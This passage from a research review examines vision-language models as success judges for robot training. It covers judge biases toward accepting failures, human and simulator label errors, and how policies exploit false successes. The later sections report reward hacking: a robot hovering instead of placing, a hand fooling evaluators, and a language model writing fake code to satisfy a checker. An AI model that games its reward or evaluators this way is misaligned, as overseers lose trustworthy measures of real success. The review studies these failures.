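which is 1 if both point in the same direction. They chose pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They then wrote questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both pictures, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Of the VLMs tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that.

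The differences fell into nine patterns, including orientation, position and the state of an object, all of which can determine whether a robot has succeeded. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs that use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This is consistent with the encoder causing the errors but doesn't prove it, since some patterns may be hard for any model. Because the researchers selected pictures that CLIP confuses, the test also doesn't measure what share of a VLM's ordinary errors comes from its encoder.

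Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, attribute the errors to the language model. In one of their tests, which is close to an abstract version of judging contact, models see two filled circles and have to say whether they touch or overlap. The four commercial models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 76 to 94% of the time. In other tests, models did much better when the researchers moved shapes or letters farther apart.

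To find where the information was lost, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal vectors, on the encoder's output in each of two small open models. The probes answered the circle question correctly more than 99% of the time, while the complete models were correct 73% and 84% of the time. The language models had failed to report a gap between the circles that the encoders had preserved.

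However, a probe has the advantage of training on thousands of examples of a single question, while the VLM has to answer without such practice. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the language model could easily have used it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) adds that the gap between probe and model may arise only because the model favors one of the possible answers. If adjusting for that preference closes the gap, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure.

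### Newer tests of encoder and language model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the method by placing probes after the encoder, after the layer that connects it to the language model, and at the language model's output. Researchers have since tried to count how often a model encodes the evidence but still answers wrongly.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two open models about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. A language model's last step turns a vector into a ranking of all the words it could produce. The researchers applied this step at every layer to the vectors for the object's part of the image and checked whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above alternatives such as "green". One probe combined these rankings, and another tested whether the model had located the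 object. If both probes were positive but the model's answer was wrong, the researchers counted the evidence as encoded but unused.

By this count, 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B were failures to use evidence that the model had encoded. Because the probes make mistakes too, the researchers also calculated a cautious lower limit. If the probes find no evidence in a share m of the errors, and in a larger share m₋ after the researchers add noise to the object, the share of unused evidence is at least

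1 − m/m₋

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the limit is 77.5%, which implies an m₋ of about 69%. The limit for Qwen is 61.0%.

The researchers then increased the models' attention to the object's part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. Color, material and shape are also easier to put into words than a two-millimeter gap, so these percentages may not apply to judgments about contact.

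*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) largely removes the probe's training advantage. Its hardest task is to count the blocks of each color in an object made of 10 to 15 colored blocks, shown from two opposite sides. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, while the best of sixteen models did so 7.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%, but a probe on the vectors entering its language model reached 65.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model, but not the encoder, on the same 800 objects they had used to train the probe, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. The encoder had therefore supplied enough information for most of the objects, but the language model had not learned to use it before fine-tuning.

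The fine-tuned model still did not use its new ability consistently. It correctly identified the most common colors 35.0% of the time when asked from the images, but 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. A judge might likewise be able to describe where a peg is and still get the verdict wrong. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet found something similar with physics videos, where models that identified the relevant objects were hardly better at predicting the outcome.

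Image encoders can also preserve geometry. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tests how well models judge the slant of a textured surface, a problem related to seeing whether a peg is tilted. A probe recovered two measures of slant from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with R² values of 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 means perfect prediction. The researchers place the bottleneck where the visual information enters the language model. *Readout Blindness* (2026) similarly finds that encoders retain spatial directions that the models' scores don't reflect.

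Some evidence points the other way. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tries to reconstruct pictures from a model's visual tokens. With Gemma 4 and Fuyu, in versions without a separate vision encoder, the reconstructions contained readable short text in 21 and 22 of 24 cases, respectively. With Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, which have an encoder, the method located the text but recovered none of it. Fine detail is therefore harder to extract after an encoder has processed the image, though the failed reconstructions don't prove that it is gone, since another method might recover it. The density of the token grid also made a large difference.

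Vision and judgment are not cleanly separate parts of a VLM. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) finds that language models that receive image patches directly, without a separate encoder, learn to do the encoder's work themselves. The language model also changes the visual information it receives. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), probes that outline objects improved through the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then got sharply worse.

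A direct test would compare models with and without an encoder on the same robot recordings. Gemma 4 comes in both kinds, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes only the 12-billion-parameter version as having no encoder, so comparing it with the 31B judge would mix the effect of the encoder with that of size. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by giving both kinds of model the same pixels and the same number of visual tokens.

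### What a model writes and what it has registered

One comparison does use robot recordings. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting progress scores from the same models. In an older method, the model receives the frames in shuffled order and writes a number for each. In the new method, it receives longer and longer portions of the video, with a statement that the robot completes the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word.

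In 497 successful attempts, the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames was 0.32 for Qwen3-VL-8B when it wrote the scores as numbers and 0.94 when the scores were the probability of "True". For Molmo2-8B, the correlations were about zero and 0.62. Both open models had evidently detected more of the robot's progress than their written numbers showed.

But the methods also differ in whether the frames are in order, so skipping the written number can't account for the whole gain. On another set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with written numbers (0.57) than with the probability (0.43). The researchers suggest that the chat format Google's interface requires may be partly responsible. A score that just rose as the video got longer would also do well on successful attempts. The researchers checked that the score also depends on the instruction, but a model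 can follow progress well and still miss a failed grasp at the end.

### Does the judge lean toward success?

A model can also detect the relevant detail, describe it as uncertain and still answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B and report that it often does this, as if an attempt counted as a success unless failure was proved. In the case of the dropped apple, by contrast, the model reported something that wasn't in the images.

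The researchers base this account on the same informal reading of errors as their findings about contact, and on the reasoning of only this one model. They assume, but have not shown, that other judges behave the same way. The model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what led to its verdict.

Gemma's reasoning was about 28% longer when its verdict was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. This makes it unlikely that the model fails because it reasons too briefly about hard cases. It doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, since a difficult recording could lead to both more text and more mistakes. To test that, researchers would have to vary the length of the reasoning on the same recordings.

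Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, ran experiments of this kind, mainly on AI agents that use websites and desktop software. They gave fourteen models a record of each attempt, with screenshots and actions. The models consistently tended to accept flawed work, which the paper calls agreement bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 45% of the failed attempts and rejected only 6% of the successful ones. With maximum reasoning, it still accepted 36% of the failures. GPT-5 was more balanced, accepting 22% of the failures and rejecting 14% of the successes.

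The researchers then had each model write down what a successful attempt would involve before it saw the attempt. With this step, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning accepted 24% of the failures, down from 45%, but rejected 12% of the successes, up from 6%. The images of the attempt and the encoder did not change, so neither can account for the errors that disappeared. The study is weaker evidence of how many of a robot judge's errors have the same cause, because a screenshot often includes text that gives the outcome and a picture of a gripper doesn't. The researchers also trace many of the remaining errors to poor integration of vision and language.

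A bias toward reporting success may explain many of Gemma's errors, but not all VLMs that judge robots have this bias. GPT-5 in the *OSCAR* test and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in the cluttered simulated scenes both erred mainly by marking successes as failures.

### Training data as a possible source

Models may expect success because they have mostly seen success. People who record robots usually want examples worth copying, so successes can far outnumber failures, as they do in two of the collections behind FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues could use 11,633 successful attempts and 838 failed ones from RH20T, a large collection of remotely controlled robot movements, so 93% of the usable attempts succeeded. In the assembly collection, 89% did. A model that learns from such recordings could do well by assuming that a gripper that closes around a part will also lift it.

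The critic that Sudhakar and colleagues trained only on successes shows how a lack of failures in the training data affects a small specialized model. We don't know whether the same lack explains the behavior of Gemini or Gemma, because nobody has retrained such a model on more failures to see whether its verdicts change.

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's default verdict. Two specialist models in FailBench both started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, but RoboReward-8B accepted all 30 kitchen failures while ViFailback-8B rejected 20 of them. Their training data and methods differ, so the share of failures in the training data may not be the only reason.

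Agreement bias also appears in tasks on shopping sites and in office software, so robot videos can't be the whole explanation. Andrade and colleagues suggest two broader causes. Models may learn facts in pretraining that they later fail to apply when the information takes another form, and training on human ratings may teach them to favor answers that please people over true ones. The researchers did not test either suggestion by changing how a model was trained.

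## Do human teachers avoid these mistakes?

Human teachers only partly avoid these mistakes. People usually label robot recordings more accurately than the VLMs tested alongside them, but they also misjudge light contact, and a single camera angle can mislead them. In two recent studies, pairs of people who labeled the same attempts agreed on 92.5% and 95.4% of their labels.

### People and models on the same recordings

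Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, collected 6,500 rollouts in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen where a robot performs short actions such as closing a door or turning a knob. One person labeled every rollout, and a second independently relabeled 1,000 of them. The researchers compared other verdicts with the first person's labels:

| Source of the verdict | Agreement | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
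|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second person (1,000 rollouts) | 95.4% | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.1% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| The simulator's own success check | 69.1% | 22.3% | 37.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed with the first person about three times as often as the second person did. But the first person had seen the scene before the robot moved and could replay unclear attempts, while the model received only the instruction and 18 small images from the final second. If the task is to lower the heat under a kettle, those images don't show whether the robot turned the knob up or down.

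The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol write out the conditions for success in advance, using the initial scene, a picture of the target object and a generated picture of the goal. When it judged the same final images, its agreement rose to 96.9%. In this test, therefore, most of the gap between model and person came from missing context and an unclear standard, not from an inability to see the result.

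This doesn't make the model a better judge than a person, because the score measures agreement with one person, mistakes included. Agreement between two people is also an imperfect measure of their accuracy. If both make independent errors at the same rate e, they disagree on a share

2e(1 − e)

of the attempts. A disagreement of 4.6% then implies that each is wrong about 2.4% of the time. If both make the same mistake because the same view misleads them, they agree, and the true error rate is higher.

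The gap between people and models is similar for more detailed labels. In *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two people reviewed descriptions of what went wrong in simulated attempts and whether the robot recovered. They agreed on 92.5% of the descriptions, and a third person settled the differences. A Gemini model's descriptions matched the settled version on 82.2%.

People's remaining errors, like the models', often involve contact. In *WAtcher* (2026), two people labeled 300 short stretches of robot video for hazards and agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of them. Most disagreements involved grazing contacts too light to reach the hazard threshold. *SafeStage* (2026) does not treat human video labels as an error-free reference, because brief contacts and small clearances can be hard to see. In the earlier test of collisions with a mobile robot's surroundings, a human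 expert with two camera views did no better than GPT-5.5.

### Basic visual tasks

In 2024, models were far behind people even on simple visual questions. *BLINK* (Fu et al., 2024) turned 14 classic computer vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. People answered 95.7% correctly, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4V, 45.7% for Gemini and about 38% for random guessing.

Newer models have caught up with humans on some tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, scoring 96.0, and came close in visual grounding, scoring 93.1. Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes.

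But on *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes only questions that people had solved, the same model scored just 31.7% on grounding and 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination, its best category. These scores are generous, since the model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. Tests of the same ability can evidently differ greatly in difficulty, so a high score on one doesn't establish that a model sees as well as a person.

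People outperform models most on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to follow a sequence through it. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 such problems. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

Neither FailBench nor *RoboReward* reports how accurately people judge its recordings under the same conditions as the models. It is therefore unclear how far, if at all, Gemini 3 Flash's average of 0.77 on FailBench falls below human level. On the assembly recordings, where no judge exceeded 0.60, a person limited to the same video might also make many mistakes.

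### Beside the robot or in front of a screen

Human labels can come from an operator who stands beside the robot or from an annotator who sees only the recording. An operator can bend down to look for a gap between the gripper and the cup, walk around the table, or tug on a peg to check that it is seated. An annotator can't do any of this, but can usually pause the video and replay the moment when the gripper closed.

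A VLM judge often has neither advantage, because it receives a fixed set of frames that someone else chose. Some newer systems let the model request more frames or close-ups, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when it labeled recordings for RoboGrade. This gives the model some choice of where to look, but it still can't move the camera after the attempt is over.

People also have a lifetime of experience handling objects. Someone who has plugged in many cables may know that the last few millimeters need a firm push, and may look for that push in the video. This experience probably helps, but none of the comparisons above measures how much.

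In FailBench, an on-site operator labeled the trials with low-cost arms, and the operators who recorded RH20T rated their own attempts from 0 to 9. These labels may depend on evidence that no camera recorded. If the operator felt that a peg was loose but it looks seated in every frame, the judge's "success" counts as an error that no amount of visual skill could have prevented. For *RoboReward*, by contrast, people checked each label in the test set against the video.

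Researchers could measure how often this happens by having an operator and a video annotator label the same attempts independently. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

### The 2017 grasping illusion

People can make mistakes when they judge a robot's behavior from one view. A well-known case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short clips.

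OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object without gripping it, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it had grasped the object.

As with the fingertip in front of the cup, the gap lay along the camera's line of sight, so it was invisible in the image. A person in the room could detect the gap by moving their head or by using the slightly different views from their two eyes. A flat clip from a fixed camera allows neither, so knowing what a real grasp looks like isn't enough to judge whether the clip shows one.

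The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the human evaluators to estimate from the clips. This is a single example without an error rate, so it doesn't establish how often people make such mistakes, but it does show that replacing a VLM with a person won't reliably solve the problem if the person gets the same single view.

### Errors in human labels

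Researchers often check the reference labels they use to test judges, but seldom all of them. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of FailBench but don't say how many attempts they replaced, so it is hard to estimate how many label errors remain in the rest. One collection, from five robot setups, came from a source that didn't document any human checking, and for that one they reviewed all 257 eligible clips before choosing 120.

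*RoboReward* had a person check every label in its test set and discarded any example that failed the check. This makes the labels more trustworthy but may also remove attempts that are hard for anyone to judge.

A reviewer who sees a proposed label may also be inclined to accept it. The people who checked the labels for RoboGrade could see the initial labels. Even so, *RoboGrade* reports that the initial and final verdicts on task completion matched in only 73.2% of the 756 attempts flagged for review. The flagged attempts were unusually uncertain, so the mismatch rate among them isn't the error rate for the whole collection.

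Some disagreements have no clear right answer. In *RoboGaze* (2026), trained annotators decided whether computer-generated robot videos contained a failure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If half of the videos contained a failure, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that two annotators gave the same answer about 87% of the time.

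*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), which also tests computer-generated videos, finds that models often disagree with people on the same videos that people disagree about among themselves. One cause is an unclear tolerance, such as how dark a room must be before the lights count as off. Another is that people differ on which small flaws matter.

### Errors in simulator labels

A simulator can't interpret an instruction, so a programmer has to write a success checker, a rule that turns object positions and other recorded values into a verdict. If the rule is wrong, the simulator's labels can be wrong too.

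*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. An AI agent compared each instruction with the checker's code and proposed 568 situations in which the two might disagree. It then tried to create these situations in the simulator and ran the original checker, which gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. A separate VLM, which had not seen the code, examined pictures of each case and rejected about two thirds.

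After removing duplicates, the researchers had 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two people independently confirmed every one.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | Defects that credit failures | Defects that reject successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 40 | 21 |

In RoboTwin 2.0, many checkers read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. One counted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimeters above. RoboCasa365's rules were often too loose. For example, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as inside it. RoboDojo's rules often required something the instruction didn't mention. One rejected a figure 8 because it was rotated 180 degrees, although it looks the same that way.

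Even a simulator's record of contact can be misleading. In three tasks that involve pressing something, such as a bell, RoboTwin's checkers accepted contact points that the simulator reported between objects up to two centimeters apart. When Song and colleagues required real contact, the success rate of one policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20% on the bell task.

The researchers repaired the defects in the checkers and scored the same rollouts with the old and new versions. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the verdict changed in 3.1 to 5.6% of rollouts, depending on the policy. The largest change was 9.1%, for a policy on RoboDojo, but that test covered only 11 tasks with known defects and ten attempts at each. None of the repairs changed the ranking of the policies.

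Lyu and colleagues found a much larger problem in RoboCasa365, where the simulator's checks disagreed with a person on 31% of rollouts. For the same policy, Song and colleagues' repairs changed only 6.1% of verdicts on 13 defective tasks. The studies chose different tasks, and Song and colleagues repaired only defects they could demonstrate clearly, while Lyu and colleagues counted every disagreement with a person.

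They also differ on the direction of the errors. In the audit, 17 of the 18 defects in RoboCasa365 counted failures as successes. But in the 6,500 labeled rollouts, the checks passed about 46% while the person passed 58%. With four other policies, the checks' pass rate was 12 to 40 percentage points higher than that of Lyu and colleagues' VLM-based evaluator. People reviewed all 8,677 of those disagreements without knowing either verdict, and they sided with the evaluator in 95.4%. Whether a checker is too strict or too lenient overall can therefore depend on which policy it scores.

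### How label errors change a judge's score

Suppose a judge is right about 90% of attempts, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge's measured accuracy is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The judge loses credit when it is right and the label is wrong, and occasionally gains credit when both are wrong. If the judge is right on 90% of attempts and 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy can range from 85%, when every wrong label falls on an attempt it got right, to 95%, when every wrong label falls on an attempt it also got wrong.

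Blind spots are more worrying when people share them. If a person and a VLM both see a hand in front of an object and wrongly report a grasp, the test counts the VLM's answer as correct.

A model trained on a checker's labels can also learn the checker's errors. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on simulated attempts, using RoboTwin's verdicts as the success labels. The model reached 97.6% balanced accuracy on new attempts, also measured against RoboTwin's verdicts. Since the audit found defects in half of RoboTwin 2.0's 50 tasks, some of that agreement may come from reproducing the checkers' mistakes.

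## What does a robot learn when failures are labeled as successes?

The robot usually still learns the task if the judge's mistakes are random, but more slowly. If the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure, the robot can learn to produce that failure instead. In one simulated nut-assembly task, the rewards from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

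### Copying the accepted attempts

Filtered imitation is the simplest case, because the policy just copies the recordings that the judge accepts. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the accepted recordings is then

(1 − s)f / [sa + (1 − s)f]

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 18 successes and 24 failures, so 57% of the training data shows failures. If the policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 72 successes and 6 failures, so about 8% of the training data shows failures.

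Filtering improves even the weak policy's data, raising the share of successes from 20% to 43%. If each new policy reproduced the accepted recordings in the same proportions, every round of filtering and training would multiply the ratio of successes to failures by a/f, which is 3 here. Three rounds would then raise the success rate from 20% to 87%.

This assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failure. Suppose instead that it accepts 80% of the attempts in which the gripper ends up hovering above the plate with the cup, but only 10% of other failures. If 20 of the first 100 attempts succeed, 20 end in hovering and 60 fail in other ways, this judge accepts 27.5% of all failures, slightly fewer than the first judge. The results are still much worse:

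| Share of attempts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Successes, judge with random errors | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| Successes, judge that accepts hovering | 20% | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Hovering, judge that accepts hovering | 20% | 40% | 43% | 41% |

The second judge removes nearly all the other failures, but the robot still hovers in about two of every five attempts. Each round multiplies the ratio of successes to hovering by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

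Real judges can make errors on this scale. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the policy π0.5 on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and scooping snacks, with a judge based on Qwen3-VL-4B. They checked the judge against 40 attempts labeled by hand. When it simply answered yes or no, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the accepted attempts were failures. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, the policy initially succeeded only 22% of the time. At the same error rates, about 70% of the accepted drawings would be failures.

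The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. They used the judge to filter videos in which a generative model predicted what the policy would do, and they labeled the real attempts themselves. After two rounds, copying only the real successes raised the average success rate from 46.0% to 75.2%. Adding the predicted attempts the judge accepted raised it to 86.8%. An imperfect judge can evidently supply useful training data. But the researchers did not train a policy with the looser yes-or-no labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the extra false successes would have done.

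### When hovering earns more than placing

In reinforcement learning, a policy shifts toward whatever earns more reward, so it can move far from the behavior it started with. Suppose the judge gives 1 for an attempt it accepts and 0 for any other, and its errors are random. A policy that succeeds with probability s then earns, on average,

f + (a − f)s

With the first judge, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.6s. A policy that always fails still earns 0.3 on average, but the reward rises with the true success rate s, so the policy that earns the most is also the best at the task.

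The factor a − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, measures how much of the learning signal remains. Gemini 3 Flash's average of 0.77 on FailBench would therefore leave 54% of the signal, but the thirteen judges' average of 0.52 on assembly would leave only 4%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with random errors, adds that if a judge accepts failures more often than successes, the factor is negative and learning runs in the wrong direction.

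Language models can tolerate many random errors of this kind, though the tolerance depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models' answers during training. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The performance of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

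A blind spot can change which behavior earns the most. Take the judge that accepts 90% of successes, 80% of hovering attempts and 10% of other failures. A policy that really tries to place the cup and succeeds half the time earns

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

A policy that manages to hover above the plate 95% of the time earns

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

Training therefore favors hovering, even though hovering never puts the cup on the plate. Attempts to place the cup would have to succeed about 83% of the time to earn as much reward. A policy is unlikely to be that reliable early in training, and once it switches to hovering, it no longer practices letting go.

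Testing the judge beforehand might give little warning. The judge's balanced accuracy is 0.88 if 5% of the failures in the test recordings show hovering, but it drops to 0.57 if hovering later makes up 95% of the failures.

### Controlled tests with arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checking errors by training two small language models on arithmetic. They knew every correct answer, so they could add chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, while systematic false successes could stop it early or undo it.

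One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like program code, followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" instead, the model began its answers with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%.

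The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded behavior and on whether that behavior usually accompanied correct answers. A rewarded phrase that was rare at first and usually accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear during training. By the same reasoning, a robot policy is more likely to learn hovering if it already hovers fairly often.

Another checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the model closer to the exact answer, and accuracy leveled off below the normal result. A robot could stall in the same way once it reliably brought a peg close enough to its hole for the judge to label the attempt a success.

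Results got worse when the researchers made the checker stricter by having it accept near-misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. A camera could create a similar one-sided error if it hid the gap when a part stopped short but clearly showed when the part went too far.

Gupta and Joshi's survey reaches the same general conclusion, that the harm depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs at first. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Some of a judge's errors may be harder for a robot to exploit than for a language model, because the robot has to carry out a physical movement rather than just add a word to its answer.

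### Rising reward without success

When failures are labeled as successes, a robot can learn to earn more reward without completing its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using only rewards from Qwen3-VL-8B. The model judged the attempt at every time step and often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. In five training runs, the policy collected more and more reward from these false successes, but its true success rate stayed at zero.

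A separate check of the judge helps explain why. The researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips that each began at the start and ended at a different moment. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended before the task was complete but only 0.6% of those that showed it complete, so it was more likely to reward an unfinished attempt than a finished one. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a blind spot, because even random errors at these rates would push learning in the wrong direction.

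The researchers then developed Demo2Reward, a method that rewrites the judge's instructions before the robot starts training. A second VLM receives a demonstration with correct labels, the current instructions, and examples that the judge got wrong, and it proposes new instructions. The system keeps them if they improve the score

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

The small weight of 0.01 means the system will give up many correct acceptances to avoid a few false ones. A judge that rejected everything would score 1.00, and a perfect judge would score only 1.01. The researchers ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best result, to avoid settling on instructions that make the judge reject everything.

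These are the shares of clips that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted with the original and the rewritten instructions:

| Task | Failures, original | Failures, rewritten | Successes, original | Successes, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
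| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The zeros for the rewritten instructions are optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same clips they had used to choose the instructions. The failures in these clips are also unfinished parts of good demonstrations, so they don't include the mistakes a policy makes while learning.

Still, the rewritten instructions led to better policies. In these tests, the judge gave only one verdict, at the end of each attempt. On the can and square-nut tasks, these policies succeeded more often than those trained with the original instructions. On four other simulated tasks, including placing the nut on the peg, the success rate rose by up to 40%. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to the rate achieved with correct rewards.

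On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the rewritten instructions did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success rule. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions. This result is an average of three training runs on one task. The gripper already held the lid at the start, and the success rule checked only the gripper's position, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging a grasp or a release.

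Some of the rewritten instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, and one of several versions for closing a box requires the robot to lift the box off the table. The researchers suggest that such descriptions match how the model perceives the scene. But these instructions might create new blind spots if the lighting or the camera changed, and the researchers warn that instructions chosen from a few demonstrations may not suit new visual conditions.

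### False successes compared with missed successes

The square-nut task is the clearest sign that false successes can do more harm than missed successes. The rewritten instructions made the judge miss 93% of successful clips instead of 67%, and the factor a − f fell from 0.32 to 0.07. The policy did better even though learning should have slowed down if the errors had been random. Perhaps the few failures the judge had accepted before the rewrite were ones the policy could learn to repeat.

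The two kinds of error also have different effects in filtered imitation. More attempts can make up for missed successes, but they don't lower the share of failures in the data. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, while a stricter judge that accepts 45% of successes and 5% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.70. With a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, however, failures make up 57% of the recordings the first judge accepts and 31% of those the stricter judge accepts. The stricter judge also leaves less data, since it accepts 13 of 100 attempts instead of 42.

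Researchers warned about false successes before current VLMs existed. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three computer games, using two versions of a reward from models like CLIP. In one of the games, Atari's Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. Across the three games, agents trained with the two versions scored 41% and 49% lower than agents rewarded for seeing something new.

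Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error directly by starting with perfect rewards and either removing some or adding small rewards where the agent had achieved nothing. The added rewards lowered the final score more. In their mathematical analysis, false successes raise the upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, while missed successes do not change it.

Neither argument is conclusive. An upper limit doesn't determine how badly a policy will do, and removing a percentage of the rewards doesn't introduce the same amount of error as adding rewards to that percentage of the map. The researchers also acknowledge that correct rewards were extremely rare in their games, which may exaggerate the harm of false successes, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore.

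Newer tests with random errors find a smaller difference between the two kinds of error. In results that Gupta and Joshi take from *Rate or Fate?*, a language model learned to write programs with rewards that kept 30% of the learning signal. It scored 16.0 when most errors were missed successes and 14.6 when most were false successes, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also used program tests as the reward and tried 25 combinations of the two error rates. The best score during training was 0.888 with 50% missed successes and 30% false successes, and 0.864 with the rates swapped. But when the rates were 50% and 15%, the score was lower with mostly missed successes (0.860) than with mostly false ones (0.886). Nearly every combination had only one training run, and the paper concludes that the differences don't establish that either kind of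 error is generally worse.

The difference is larger when the errors are systematic. One of Egashira and colleagues' checkers rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can often avoid what the judge wrongly rejects and still do the task. For example, if a judge misses successes whenever the arm blocks the view of the cup, the policy can learn to move the arm away at the end.

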